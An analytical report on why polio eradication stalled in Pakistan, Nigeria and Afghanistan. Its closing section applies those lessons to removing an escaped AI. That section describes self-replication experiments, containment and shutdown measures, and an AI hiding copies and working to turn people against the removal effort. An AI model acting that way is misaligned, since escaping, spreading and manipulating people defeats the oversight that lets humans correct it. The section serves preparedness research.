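Polio vaccination fell more among girls than boys. For each standard deviation increase in Islamist support, the share who received a first polio dose fell by 4.5 percentage points among boys and 7.3 among girls, and the share who received every dose fell by 3.6 points among boys and 9.2 among girls. This fits the rumour that the vaccine was meant to sterilise Muslim girls in particular. For measles, the estimated difference between the sexes was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

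### Whether parents refused or vaccinators stayed away

Vaccination can fall because fewer parents want it or because fewer vaccinators offer it. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann obtained official records of the polio drives in each district and month. After the disclosure, the number of drives changed similarly in districts with more and less Islamist support, and the estimated fall in polio vaccination is still about 6 points after controlling for the drives. The Taliban's violent campaign against vaccinators began in July 2012, when the youngest children in the sample were born.

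Parents also turned away from other kinds of medicine. On average, 92% of parents whose child had been ill in the past two weeks consulted a hospital, clinic or government health worker, but that share fell by 6 percentage points for each standard deviation of Islamist support. The share of mothers who gave birth with a traditional attendant, 33% on average, rose by about 4 points for each standard deviation. A shortage of polio vaccinators would not explain either change, or why girls missed more doses than boys.

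This is good evidence that demand fell, though supply may have fallen too. The official records count drives and the children that planners meant to reach, so they would not show whether frightened teams skipped hostile streets. Some parents may also have still trusted the vaccine but feared reprisals for accepting it. Controlling for the number of clashes involving the Taliban in each district barely changes the results, but quiet threats from neighbours would not appear in those counts.

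### What the comparison cannot show

The study does not show how much vaccination fell in Pakistan as a whole. If every parent in the country had become equally suspicious, vaccination would have fallen by the same amount in every district and the estimated effect would be zero. The survey also left out the Federally Administered Tribal Areas (FATA), a conflict zone on the Afghan border where the government lacked full control.

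It also cannot separate the effect of the ruse from that of the propaganda that used it, since both reached the same parents at about the same time. Pakistan's mainstream media covered the ruse widely, yet vaccination fell more where fewer people used or trusted those media. It also fell more where more people both relied on religious leaders for news and supported the Taliban. This suggests that propaganda caused much of the decline, but the data on media habits come from a 2013 survey, and the events may already have changed those habits by then.

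Other causes of anger are hard to rule out. The raid that killed bin Laden took place without Pakistan's consent, only two months before the disclosure. The polio comparison leaves out babies born just before and just after the disclosure, so it can't separate resentment of the raid from distrust of vaccinators. Vaccination also fell more where more people knew about American drone strikes on militants in FATA. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann treat this knowledge as a sign of exposure to Taliban propaganda, which often condemned the strikes, but anger at the strikes could have reduced vaccination without any propaganda.

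The study's reliance on vaccination cards also affects what the polio result means. Pakistani children get most of their polio drops from teams that come to the door, and the study counts a child as unvaccinated if the parents remember such a visit but the card does not show it. Only 3.6% of parents said their child had received no polio vaccine, and the share was even lower in the 2012–13 survey. The study does not use parents' memories because they are unreliable, but far more than 42% of children must have had some polio vaccine, and a fall in recorded doses need not mean an equal fall in protection.

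### Polio cases before and after the disclosure

Yearly counts of wild polio cases make it hard to defend a simple version of the common claim that the ruse caused polio's return in Pakistan. The counts come from *Eradication and Current Status of Poliomyelitis in Pakistan* for 2008, CDC for 2009 and 2010, and later reports in the series *Progress toward poliomyelitis eradication* for the other years.

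| Year | Wild polio cases in Pakistan | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 118 | insecurity stops vaccination drives in much of the north-west |
| 2009 | 89 | |
| 2010 | 144 | severe floods; American drone strikes peak |
| 2011 | 198 | bin Laden raid in May; disclosure of the ruse in July |
| 2012 | 58 | vaccination bans from June; killings of vaccinators from July |
| 2013 | 93 | |
| 2014 | 306 | |
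| 2015 | 54 | |

Polio cases in Pakistan were rising well before the disclosure. They grew by 62% in 2010, and the country had 120 in the first nine months of 2011, up from 93 in the same months of 2010. The *Progress toward poliomyelitis eradication* report for 2012–13 attributes the surge mainly to people fleeing the floods, low routine vaccination, and badly run vaccination drives that officials had neglected.

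In 2012, the first full year after the disclosure, cases fell by 71% to the fewest since 2007, although Mullaney and Hassan write that polio "flared up again in 2012". The share of sewage samples containing wild virus also fell, from 65% in 2011 to 36% in 2012, so the drop in cases was not just luck in who became paralysed. Vaccination drives had improved under a new emergency plan that held managers to account.

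A fall in cases does not prove the ruse was harmless. Children whose parents refused vaccine in late 2011 could still catch polio years later, and better vaccination drives elsewhere may have hidden the damage. Still, anyone who blames the ruse for the increase in cases has to explain the two-year delay.

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann find that, after the disclosure, each additional standard deviation of Islamist support was associated with 0.83 more polio cases per district per year, nearly as many as the average district's total of 0.89. But they had case counts only for 2009, 2010, 2011 and 2014, which leaves out the low years of 2012 and 2013. They also treat all of 2011 as coming after the disclosure, though the news broke in July. Their data exclude FATA, so they cover only about 400 of the country's 737 cases in those four years. The result suggests that polio shifted towards Islamist-leaning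 districts, but it does not explain the national epidemic of 2014.

### The Waziristan bans

A more direct cause of that epidemic was a ban on vaccination. In June 2012 militant leaders in North and South Waziristan, two districts of FATA, forbade polio drives until the United States stopped its drone strikes. Common Dreams (2012) reported that leaflets issued for one of the leaders, Mullah Nazir, called the vaccinators American spies. The ban cut off about 350,000 children from vaccination. Like Kano's government, the militants used a holdout's bargaining power, but no health official could meet their demand.

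The effect on vaccination was severe. *Progress toward poliomyelitis eradication* estimates coverage from the vaccination histories of young children paralysed by something other than polio. In FATA, the share of these children who had never received polio vaccine rose from 18% in 2012 to 46% in 2013 and 61% in 2014. In the rest of Pakistan it was 1.5% in both 2013 and 2014. The numbers of children were small and some of the histories relied on parents' memories, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss. If the ruse had turned parents against polio drops across the country, the share outside FATA should have been much higher.

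Cases followed the same pattern. FATA, with about 2% of Pakistan's people, had 117 of the country's 170 polio cases (69%) in the first eight months of 2014. The same report also gives 69% as the share of cases in the areas under the ban, but its regional breakdown shows that this is the share for all of FATA. North Waziristan had 56% of FATA's cases in 2013 and 2014.

*How Drone Strikes and a Fake Vaccination Program Have Inhibited Polio Eradication* (2017) argues that the CIA's sham vaccination drive made militants more determined to disrupt vaccination. From 2004 to 2012, polio cases and drone strikes in Pakistan rose and fell together. Strikes peaked at 128 in 2010, and cases reached 198 a year later, according to Kennedy's *Pakistan, Polio and the CIA*. Some people suspected that vaccinators were gathering information for the strikes. From 2013, strikes became rarer while polio increased.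 The 2017 paper attributes this change to the sham drive, which seemed to confirm the militants' suspicions.

That explanation is plausible, but it can't be tested with national yearly totals. The drone strikes peaked in the same year as the floods, and the floods alone could account for much of the rise in cases. The ban would also have raised cases after 2012 whatever the militants' reason for it. They made an end to drone strikes the condition for lifting it, and used the charge of spying to justify it.

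Militants had also banned vaccination before the ruse became public. *Islamist insurgency and the war against polio* reports that vaccination was banned in north-west Pakistan in 2007 over infertility rumours like those in Nigeria, and that the head of vaccination in Bajaur, another part of FATA, was assassinated that year. In June 2011, a month before the disclosure, *Pakistan launches immunization drive against polio, targets 32 million children* reported that fighters had killed health workers and that tribal leaders were calling the vaccine a Western conspiracy.

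The ruse therefore can't have created this hostility, and the Waziristan leaders might have banned vaccination without it. But it gave them a documented example of a vaccination drive used as cover by the CIA, which may have won them more support and made it harder for local people to object. On this evidence the ruse probably contributed to the epidemic of 2014, but nobody can say how many of the 306 cases would not have happened without it.

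Parents could have several grievances at once. NextBillion's *Pakistan Battles Polio, and Its People's Mistrust* (2013) describes Usman, a Karachi man with a leg bowed by polio, who had his first three children vaccinated but refused the vaccine for his youngest. He was furious about the CIA's ruse and a drone strike that had killed an acquaintance's son. In January 2013 his two-year-old became the first child in the world that year to be paralysed by polio.

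### Attacks on vaccinators

Gunmen killed a polio worker in Karachi in July 2012, and in December attackers struck in several districts during a national vaccination drive. By late 2013, attackers had killed 22 polio workers and four police officers. Campaign managers responded by holding drives without notice, cutting back house-to-house visits, and sending police with the teams. They also cancelled the surveys that normally follow a drive, so they could no longer tell how many children a team had missed.

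Badizadegan and Thompson (2025), in *Collateral damage from violent incidents*, searched registries and news reports for violence linked to polio vaccination worldwide from 1998 to 2024. They found 362 incidents, in which 359 people were killed and 358 injured. Pakistan accounted for 69% of the dead and injured. Vaccination staff and volunteers made up nearly half of those killed, injured or kidnapped, and police and guards more than a quarter. The count is probably incomplete, because local incidents without deaths often go unreported.

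The worst year for attacks was 2014, with 51 incidents and 64 deaths worldwide. Badizadegan and Thompson note that attacks in Pakistan increased substantially after the CIA's operation. Journalists often present the connection as settled, as McGirk (2015) does in the title *How the bin Laden Raid Put Vaccinators Under the Gun in Pakistan*. But the timing fits only loosely, because the campaign of killings began a year after the disclosure and a month after the Waziristan bans. The second-worst year was 2024, long after the operation, so militants must have other reasons to attack vaccinators.

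Nobody knew exactly who was behind the early killings. *The Final Push for Polio Eradication* suggests two motives. The attackers may have wanted to terrorise the public and government workers, knowing the world was watching the polio campaign. They may also have wanted to stop strangers going from house to house in places where wanted men were hiding. The CIA's sham drive is relevant mainly to the second motive, because it gave fugitives reason to fear vaccinators.

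### How one agency's deception discredited others

Afridi's nurses were real health workers who did not know the drive's purpose, and the vaccine they gave was apparently real too, so parents had no way to tell a drive run for the CIA from an honest one. In Kano, laboratories could test the vaccine for hormones, but no test can show that the information a vaccinator collects will never reach a spy. Polio teams also record which children they have vaccinated in each house, which an anxious family could easily mistake for intelligence work.

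The ruse gave people a reason to distrust vaccinators but no reason to think that vaccines were harmful, yet parents came to distrust both. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann point out that someone who doubts the person recommending a medicine will naturally start to doubt the medicine. Afridi's team had offered only hepatitis B vaccine, but vaccination against polio, measles, diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough also fell.

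The operation also harmed the charity Save the Children. Afridi told investigators that one of its staff had introduced him to the woman who became his CIA contact. The charity said that its only link with him was a brief meeting he had with an employee at a health conference, and former staff doubted that the CIA had used the organisation as cover. Pakistan still expelled the charity's six foreign employees. The government inquiry concluded that the CIA had "infiltrated" the charity and that the charity lacked the means to notice. Even if the inquiry was right, the charity had not knowingly taken part, and children lost the help of an organisation that had worked in Pakistan for more than 30 years.

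The CIA had little reason to weigh such harm. The operation exploited trust that health workers had earned, and vaccinators and unprotected children bore most of the harm when the operation was exposed. Robert Grenier, a former head of counterterrorism at the CIA, told Mullaney and Hassan that its counterterrorism officers know a great deal about terrorists but "don't always know the context in which something is happening". Mullaney and Hassan also report that intelligence specialists doubt anyone consulted the White House about using health workers as cover. If so, officials whose job was to find bin Laden made the decision, and nobody responsible for public health had a say.

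### The deans' protest and the CIA's pledge

Doctors' groups complained as soon as the story broke. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (Doctors Without Borders) called the ruse "a grave manipulation of the medical act", according to *MSF's outrage over CIA's fake vaccination campaign serving secret operations in Pakistan*. In January 2013 the deans of 12 leading American schools of public health wrote to President Barack Obama to demand that the government stop using health workers in covert operations. Their letter cited the resurgence of polio in Pakistan, although cases had just fallen by 71%. The recent killings of vaccinators were a stronger argument for their demand.

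In August 2013 the CIA's director ordered the agency to "make no operational use of vaccination programs, which includes vaccination workers". The deans learned of the order only on 16 May 2014, in a letter from Lisa Monaco, Obama's counterterrorism adviser. She added that the CIA would not seek or exploit genetic material obtained through vaccination programmes, and that the policy applied worldwide, to both Americans and foreigners.

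The pledge is narrower than the deans had asked for. It covers vaccination programmes but not other health work, such as a dental clinic or a malaria survey, and it binds only the CIA. As an internal order, it could presumably be withdrawn by a later director without telling anyone. Outsiders can't check whether the CIA is keeping it, and the people most in need of reassurance had just learned that the agency was willing to deceive them about a vaccine.

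The Pakistani Taliban had said in April 2013 that they would leave polio drives alone if nobody used them for spying and the vaccine met Islamic rules. The CIA's order partly met the first condition. But the Waziristan bans stayed in force, and 2014 became the worst year of the decade for both polio cases and attacks on vaccinators. The stated reason for the bans was drone strikes, so a promise about vaccination was unlikely to end them.

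## How eradication programmes have won or forced cooperation

When people refuse to cooperate with an eradication campaign, its managers can try to persuade them, bargain with them or compel them. Persuasion changes what people believe about the vaccine or whoever brings it. Bargaining offers them something they want without changing their beliefs. Compulsion punishes refusal or makes it impossible. Campaigns often combine these methods, as in the Kano settlement.

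### Persuasion in northern India

Uttar Pradesh and Bihar, two poor and crowded states in northern India, were for years among the hardest places to rid of polio. In the early 2000s a rumour spread in India that the vaccine drops were part of a Hindu nationalist plan to sterilise Muslims. The fear resembled the one in Kano, but no Indian state government stopped the vaccination drives over it, so vaccinators could keep visiting families who refused.

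UNICEF hired thousands of local people, mostly women, to visit families and talk about the vaccine. It asked imams and Muslim universities to vouch for it. In the worst-affected areas, the campaign also promoted routine vaccination, handwashing and treatment for diarrhoea. Closser, Neel and colleagues write in *From legacy to integration in the Global Polio Eradication Initiative* (2024) that UNICEF's networks in many countries were strongest where health systems were weakest, and often supported other health services too. Such help is partly a bargain, because a mother with no working clinic nearby may open the door for it whatever she thinks of the vaccine.

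India had 741 wild polio cases in 2009, 42 in 2010 and one, its last, in 2011. The fall may be partly due to changes in the vaccine as well as to the mobilisers' work. Wassilak and colleagues recount that in 2005 India switched most of its drives to a vaccine against type 1 alone, which protects better against that type per dose. Type 3 then surged in Uttar Pradesh. In 2010 the campaign introduced a new vaccine against both types and began tracking the children of migrant workers, whom earlier drives had often missed.

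The mobilisers may well have been necessary, because a better vaccine can't protect a child whose parents refuse it. But trust tends to grow slowly, so a 94% fall in cases in a single year looks more like the effect of the new vaccine. India's success shows that a campaign can overcome a sterilisation rumour without force, but not how much of that success was due to persuasion.

Pakistan tried something similar in Karachi from late 2014. It recruited women whom their neighbours trusted to visit the same households repeatedly, give the drops and talk about other health matters. The scheme spread to the riskiest parts of Peshawar and Quetta and kept growing until the end of 2018. Wassilak and colleagues think it helped to vaccinate more children, but it was expensive, and Pakistan has since cut it back. Wild polio cases rose sharply in 2019, after the scheme stopped growing, but the rise may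 have had other causes, because Pakistan had changed its government in 2018 and much of Afghanistan had banned house-to-house vaccination.

Persuading a single family can take days. *The Fight To Save What Polio Eradication Built* (Adepoju, 2026) describes an influential man in Bauchi, in northern Nigeria, who believed that illness came and went by God's will and that the foreign vaccine might be meant to reduce the local population. The community organiser Rabi'u Baswua brought in a respected Islamic leader from a nearby community instead of arguing with him, and the leader spent several days with the household until the man agreed. More than a year later, people in the settlement still call Baswua about health problems. This is one success, told by the man whose team achieved it, and organisers have less reason to tell journalists about families who still refused.

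Clerics may not be able to persuade other refusers. Nigerian officials told GPEI's Independent Monitoring Board, a panel of outside experts, that refusals increasingly come from well-educated and affluent families in gated compounds. Misinformation on global social media seems to play a part, and the usual visit from a health worker doesn't work well in these compounds.

### The Guinea worm ceasefire

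Persuading parents doesn't help if an armed group or a government won't let vaccinators in. In 1995 the former American president Jimmy Carter negotiated a ceasefire in Sudan's civil war so that health workers could fight Guinea worm. During the ceasefire, which lasted nearly six months, they handed out cloth filters to strain the tiny animals that carry the parasite out of drinking water. They also vaccinated children and treated river blindness.

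The terms of the ceasefire were unusually easy to accept. Both sides had people suffering from Guinea worm, and neither had to give up territory. Families could keep using their filters after the health workers left, so even a short truce had lasting value. But the war resumed and lasted until 2005, and southern Sudan still had thousands of cases in 2006. The ceasefire let the campaign start in places it could not otherwise have reached, but finishing the work required years of access.

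During Nigeria's last wild polio outbreak, insurgents in Borno let children with suspected polio leave for safer areas so that health workers could examine them and collect stool samples. This small concession gave the campaign some of the evidence it needed to certify Africa free of wild polio.

### Bargaining with the Taliban

Polio eradication needs a longer-lasting truce than Guinea worm eradication does. Vaccinators have to return several times a year for as long as the virus circulates, so whoever controls the territory can withdraw permission at any time. In Afghanistan, authorities and insurgents have withdrawn it repeatedly since 1996. Wassilak and colleagues describe the recent history.

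| Period | House-to-house vaccination in Afghanistan |
|---|---|
| From May 2018 | Bans in many provinces, and at times across the whole country |
| After August 2021 | The Taliban, now in power, relax most restrictions outside the south |
| March 2022 to July 2024 | Officials allow it in more and more districts, reaching 96–99% of them in June and July 2024 |
| From August 2024 | A nationwide ban, still in force in October 2025 |

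Campaigns instead vaccinate at fixed sites such as mosques. Parents then have to bring their children, so campaigns miss the children of parents who are busy or indifferent as well as those of parents who object. The Independent Monitoring Board's *The Glass Mountain* (2025) puts coverage in the south at 70–80% at most. Even that estimate is unreliable, because the south has few female vaccinators and teams that cannot enter homes cannot count the children inside. If the same children stay at home each time, coverage never reaches the 83% threshold from Barrett's simple formula. The board sees "no viable plan for zero transmission in south Afghanistan".

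At the board's meeting in July 2025, the director of Afghanistan's polio operations centre said the government would not permit house-to-house vaccination. The director said that sending women vaccinators to the south would have "negative consequences" and that people there opposed even additional fixed sites. The director also asked for changes, saying that a polio laboratory opened in February 2024 was still not working, that budget cuts were hurting the programme, and that foreign staff cost $10,000 to $20,000 a month when capable Afghans would cost about $3,000.

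These requests seem to offer a basis for trading a laboratory and local jobs for access, but GPEI is in a poor position to make such a deal. The board complains that the Afghan authorities keep receiving money "no matter how badly the programme is run", and that some people there regard polio as "an economy". GPEI could threaten to stop paying, but the threat is hard to believe because Afghan children would suffer first and the virus would spread to Pakistan. Payment by results has not worked either. The director said one such scheme, the Polio Legacy Challenge, had produced nothing tangible and had weakened the government's confidence in the idea.

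The Taliban's victory also changed whom GPEI has to bargain with. Before 2021, provincial and local authorities could override the central government, so access varied from place to place and campaigns could make local agreements. Now the central government limits direct dealings with authorities in the south. It alone could open nearly the whole country to vaccination campaigns in the summer of 2024 and close it again within weeks.

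Local cooperation has survived better in the east. Elders there support the campaign, and teams work with clusters of two or three houses and keep logbooks so they can return for children they missed. All of Afghanistan's wild polio cases in 2023 were in the east. By September 2025, the corridor linking that region to Peshawar had gone more than a year without a reported case of paralysis. But the east has relatively few sewage sampling sites, so the virus may have persisted undetected. Across Afghanistan, cases rose sharply in 2026.

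### Boycotts for clinics and clean water

In the south of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, a Pakistani province on the Afghan border, ordinary villagers often do the bargaining. Wassilak and colleagues call community boycotts the main obstacle there, and say residents object to repeated polio drives that bring no other services. IANS's *Weak healthcare system keeping polio alive in Pakistan* (2026), a news agency report on an analysis in the newspaper Dawn, adds that many communities encounter the state mainly through polio campaigns while they lack clean water, maternity care and working clinics. According to Dawn, the polio programme acknowledges that communities use boycotts as a "bargaining chip".

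A health service can at least try to meet this demand, unlike the Waziristan militants' demand for an end to drone strikes. But if one village gets a clinic by boycotting, the next has a reason to boycott too. The government could avoid this by improving services throughout the high-risk districts, whether or not people there refuse the drops. That would also satisfy Dowdle's criterion that an eradication campaign should leave something behind for poor communities.

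The villagers have reason to doubt such an offer. The Independent Monitoring Board notes that earlier Pakistani plans to deliver basic health services alongside polio vaccine were never fully carried out. A community that accepts the vaccine before it gets the clinic gives up its only leverage.

### Force in the last years of smallpox

The smallpox campaign used some force and succeeded. Between 1973 and 1975, near the end of the campaign in South Asia, American epidemiologists working for WHO intimidated local health officials and resorted to coercion to contain outbreaks. Nepali Times' *How Nepal eradicated the smallpox virus* cites the historian Paul Greenough, who found that campaign staff in India and Bangladesh sometimes relied on "heavy-handed methods". In Bihar in 1975, for example, health officials came to a tribal villager's house with police.

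Such coercion was uncommon, in South Asia as elsewhere, according to the same article. The article also criticises the campaign for explaining too little and for offering vaccination at hours when working people could hardly come, so some people who seemed to be resisting may have just found the hours inconvenient. *Multifaceted contributions*, a history of health workers in India's campaign, emphasises that the campaign engaged carefully with communities and hired temporary workers from them. Coercion helped contain outbreaks in the short run, but the campaign might have contained them without it, a little later.

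Smallpox also suited compulsion better than polio does. One dose of smallpox vaccine protected a person for years, and near the end of the campaign vaccinators needed to reach only the people around each case. The vaccine left a scar, so an inspector could see whether it had worked. Polio drops leave no mark, and every young child needs several doses. A team that forces its way into a home once will have to do so again, and by then the family may have learned to hide its children.

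Both health workers and the public disliked the smallpox campaign's methods, which may have made people less willing to accept later vaccines, though this effect is hard to trace. California Healthline's *Bodies Remember* describes how India's coercive family planning campaign created distrust that smallpox workers then met in villages. The historian Sanjoy Bhattacharya says there that "people's bodies still remember what was done to them". The most coercive phase of sterilisation came between 1975 and 1977, after India's last smallpox case, so it probably did more harm to later campaigns. It might help explain why some Indians believed, a generation later, that polio drops sterilised children, but that is a guess.

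### Police and penalties in Pakistan

Police escort many of Pakistan's polio teams to protect them, but a family that already distrusts the vaccinators may see armed men at the door as a threat. Pakistan's military leaders told the Independent Monitoring Board that heavy security often makes vaccination drives less effective.

In parts of southern Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, respected local people now accompany the teams, and the security forces keep a lower profile. Pakistan reported to the board that this approach had reached 83% of the missed children in previously inaccessible areas. The result is encouraging, but the figure is the programme's own, and the approach could only start where local leaders were willing to help.

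Pakistan has also punished parents who refuse the polio vaccine. In 2015 police in the Peshawar area arrested hundreds of them, and in 2023 the province of Sindh made refusal punishable by a fine or a short prison term. Polio cases fell in 2015, but the campaign was also improving in other ways, so the fall can't safely be credited to the arrests. Fear of arrest gives parents a reason to accept the drops, but also a reason to pretend they have accepted them.

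COVID-19 restrictions may have done more against polio than any of these measures. Wild polio nearly disappeared from Pakistan and Afghanistan between 2021 and 2023, and many people in the campaign took the credit. But Natalia Molodecky and Roland Sutter, whose analysis the board reports, found that immunity in both countries was falling at the time, to below 90%. The board's preferred explanation is that lockdowns and travel restrictions stopped infected people from carrying the virus between cities. When people began to travel freely again, polio returned. If this is right, campaign managers can't use the low case counts of those years as evidence that their methods worked.

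### False compliance

Monitors judge a polio vaccination drive by the ink marks on children's fingers. In what is called false compliance, a parent who doesn't want the vaccine and a vaccinator who wants to avoid an argument agree to mark the child's nail without giving the drops. Vaccinators can also mark unvaccinated children on their own to save work.

Nigeria's polio team told the Independent Monitoring Board that 13% of children had been falsely marked as vaccinated during campaigns. The team blamed poor training, fear of reporting low coverage and a general lack of accountability. Politicians had also given vaccination jobs to friends and relatives who were neither competent nor motivated. Wassilak and colleagues add that false marking occurred in places with no security problem, and that some vaccinators themselves doubted the vaccine's safety.

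False marks also undermine the surveys that should expose them. After a vaccination drive, surveyors check a small sample of children in each area to judge whether it meets a standard, typically 90% vaccinated. About 90% of the areas surveyed in Nigeria passed. But suppose that 95% of the children in an area have marked nails and that, as in Nigeria, 13% of all children have false marks. Only 82% received the vaccine, but the area passes because surveyors count all 95% as vaccinated.

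The harm depends on whether the same children miss out each time. If 13% of children, picked at random each time, went without vaccine in each of five drives, about 4 in 100,000 would miss all five. If the same families avoided the vaccine every time, 13% of children would have no protection after the fifth drive. False compliance is probably closer to the second case, because parents who object to the vaccine in March usually still object in May.

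Open refusal is less damaging than a false mark because the campaign knows which families to revisit. A team that records a refusal can return with a religious leader or a nurse the family knows. A false mark takes the family off the list of refusals. In the endgame, when such families make up much of the remaining work, managers who believe they have already reached them will look for the problem elsewhere.

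Pakistan and Afghanistan have reason to doubt their own vaccination figures. From 2014 to 2024, both programmes reported missing only 2–5% of children per drive on average, yet 20% of the areas surveyed in Pakistan and 25% in Afghanistan failed the 90% standard. The true results may be worse, because Wassilak and colleagues report intermittent false marking in Pakistan, and local staff carry out the surveys in Afghanistan.

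Penalties can lead to more false vaccination marks. Parents who face fines have a reason to ask for a false mark, and vaccinators who are punished for every refusal have a reason to agree. Programmes still need to hold people to account, since pressure on managers helped Pakistan improve its drives in 2012. Managers could reward accurate reports of refusals and punish false marks. Testing the blood of a sample of children for antibodies would also help, but blood tests are too costly and intrusive to use after every drive.

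### The children Pakistan still misses

Most of the children Pakistan misses in its polio drives live in places vaccinators can reach. Each national drive aims to vaccinate 45.4 million children, and insecurity directly affects about 1.2 million of them, mostly in southern Khyber Pakhtunkhwa. The Independent Monitoring Board blames poorly run drives, rather than refusals, for more than half of missed children. Untrained or demoralised teams visit a house, fail to vaccinate a child and don't go back.

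More recent figures support the same conclusion. According to IANS's *Pakistan remains one of only two countries with endemic polio* (2026), which relays a report in The Express Tribune, a single drive missed nearly a million children and more than 53,000 families refused. Even if each of those families had three young children, open refusals would account for only about 160,000 of the children missed, though false compliance could hide more refusals.

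The board also compared each local drive's coverage in Pakistan with that of the previous drive in the same place. Coverage was lower in 44% of drives over the past ten years and in 48% over the past five. Managers are supposed to improve each drive by correcting the last one's mistakes, and these figures suggest that this often doesn't happen. But a programme that was already doing well would also have many small declines, so the percentages are weaker evidence of failure than they seem.

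State of Children's *Insecurity Hampers Polio Campaign, Watchdog Told* (2026) reports that Pakistan's delegation told the board in July 2026 that insecurity was holding the campaign back. The claim is plausible because the virus is concentrated where access is worst. In 2025 more than 100,000 children in southern Khyber Pakhtunkhwa were beyond the reach of vaccination teams, and seven of the nine cases Pakistan had recorded by mid-November 2026 were in that province. Better management would reach more children nationally, but it can't eliminate the virus in places that vaccinators cannot enter.

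Even in southern Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, access problems are concentrated. By the programme's own classification, 71% of people there live in areas with good access but poorly run vaccination drives, 20% in areas where local leaders help the teams, and 9% in areas where vaccinators must still negotiate permission to go house to house.

### Which method suits which holdout

Persuasion suits families who doubt the vaccine but don't object to the campaign, if someone they trust talks to them. It is slow, and the evidence for it is mostly stories like Baswua's and programmes such as India's that changed several things at once. It can't help where parents are willing but an official keeps vaccinators out.

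Bargaining suits communities that want services the government can deliver. It is also the main option with a government or armed group that holds territory, unless an army can retake it. Troops retook parts of Borno, but about 104,000 young children still lived in insurgent-held areas in May 2018, and only 42% of them had received even one dose of polio vaccine. A bargain with rulers works best if a short period of access is enough, as it was for handing out Guinea worm filters. For polio, the agreement has to last for years, and rulers can end it quickly, as the Afghan government has done.

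Compulsion is best suited to a disease like smallpox, where one vaccination protects a person and an inspector can verify the result. It also requires a state that controls the area, which rules it out in many of the places where polio survives. Elsewhere, compulsion may lead to children having their fingers marked as vaccinated without receiving the vaccine.

The evidence for all three methods is weak because campaigns usually adopted them in an emergency, without comparable places that did something else. Pakistan could test local escorts properly by introducing them in some eligible areas before others and checking children's blood for antibodies in both.

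## What removing an escaped AI would require of governments and funders

An escaped AI is an AI system that runs on computers outside its developer's control and can copy itself to more of them. Removing one would resemble eradicating a disease, because a campaign that left a few copies running might have to start again. According to *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026), AI agents have already broken into other people's systems and out of their own restricted environments, but full escape remains hypothetical.

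### How close AI systems are to copying themselves

To spread, an AI would have to copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to another computer and run there. Researchers disagree about how much of this current systems can do. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two 2025 studies that reached opposite conclusions, and rates the evidence "speculative". Neither study showed an AI spreading without human help while also having to find computing power and avoid detection. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026), models still could not reliably complete key steps such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers.

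*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes October 2026 experiments at the AI company Anthropic on whether models could spread across cheap devices such as Android TV boxes. According to the Dispute Index's summary, *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), only GLM-5.2 completed the whole copying cycle, out of the open-weight models tested (those whose weights anyone can download). GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in a closed network in four of five trials.

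The test was much easier than a real escape would be. The machines accepted connections without a login, and the model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small for it. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication. His objection has merit because the model directing the copying never moved. But Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and a small model could fit on the devices it copied itself to.

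### What would count as success

Dowdle distinguishes eradication from extinction. Smallpox is eradicated but not extinct, because two laboratories still keep the virus. An escaped AI would likewise be eradicated once no copy was running outside human control, even if its developer kept the weights in secure storage. If the AI were an open-weight model, many people would already hold its weights legally, so extinction would be infeasible from the start.

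Eradicating an escaped AI would involve detecting it, denying it hardware, deleting its copies and verifying that none are still running or waiting to run.

A company or government would first have to notice the escape and warn the others. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, finds no clear consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control or what the best warning signs are. Detection now depends mostly on developers testing and monitoring their own models, which is little help once outsiders have downloaded and altered one. Companies' safety frameworks also set no clear threshold at which an incident becomes an emergency, whereas countries have agreed on what counts as a case of polio.

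*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the rest of the work into containment and "threat neutralization". Containment means cutting the AI off from the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity it needs to operate. Neutralization means removing the AI itself. Authorities have to do this before they lift the restrictions, or the AI can resume from roughly where it was.

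Verifying that every copy is gone may be the hardest task. Sewage tests can reveal silent polio infections, and each chain of infection ends unless it reaches new children. After a few years of clean samples, health officials can be fairly sure that the virus is gone. A stored copy of an AI gives off no such signal and doesn't expire, so a year without detections is much weaker evidence that no copies remain.

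### Matching the response to the damage

Gruetzemacher sorts the measures against an AI that resists control into three classes.

| Class | Measures | Likely harm from the measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | closer monitoring; isolating particular systems, up to a single data centre | local disruption |
| 1 | cutting networks; shutting down computing clusters or cloud regions; coordinated international action | severe economic damage, possibly including the collapse of supply chains |
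| 2 | shutting down power and production | loss of food, water and medical care for possibly billions of people |

Gruetzemacher proposes that authorities move up a class only when the AI is doing about as much damage as the new measures would. The rule sensibly limits overreaction, but once only a few copies are left, the AI is doing almost no damage, and the same comparison would favour lifting every restriction too early. The framework therefore requires authorities to keep each measure in place until they have verified that it is safe to lift. A government would then have to prolong an expensive shutdown while nothing visible was going wrong.

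The framework also covers accidents, such as AI systems that interact too fast for people to intervene. Gruetzemacher recommends handling these with automatic circuit breakers like the ones that halt stock trading in a crash, which governments could install now with fairly little political difficulty. They would be less useful against an AI that hides and adapts. Responding to such an AI requires deliberate escalation, which Gruetzemacher describes as politically difficult to prepare because national security authorities have to approve it in advance.

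### The argument that a campaign would fail

The history of disease eradication suggests a pessimistic argument with four premises:

1. Any surviving copy of the weights can restart the spread.
2. Everyone who holds a copy must therefore cooperate or be compelled to.
3. Support for the campaign fades once the visible harm fades, which happens before the last copies are gone.
4. The AI can work to weaken that support, as no virus can.

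If all four are true, a campaign to remove an escaped AI needs complete and lasting cooperation from people while the AI tries to turn them against the campaign. The polio campaign has not faced such an opponent, yet it is 26 years past its first deadline.

### Whether one copy is enough

A stored copy that nobody runs does no harm. It can restart the spread only if someone or something runs it on suitable hardware. The most capable models run on specialised chips, most of them in large data centres that governments can find and switch off. If an escaped AI needed such chips, authorities could stop it without finding every stored copy.

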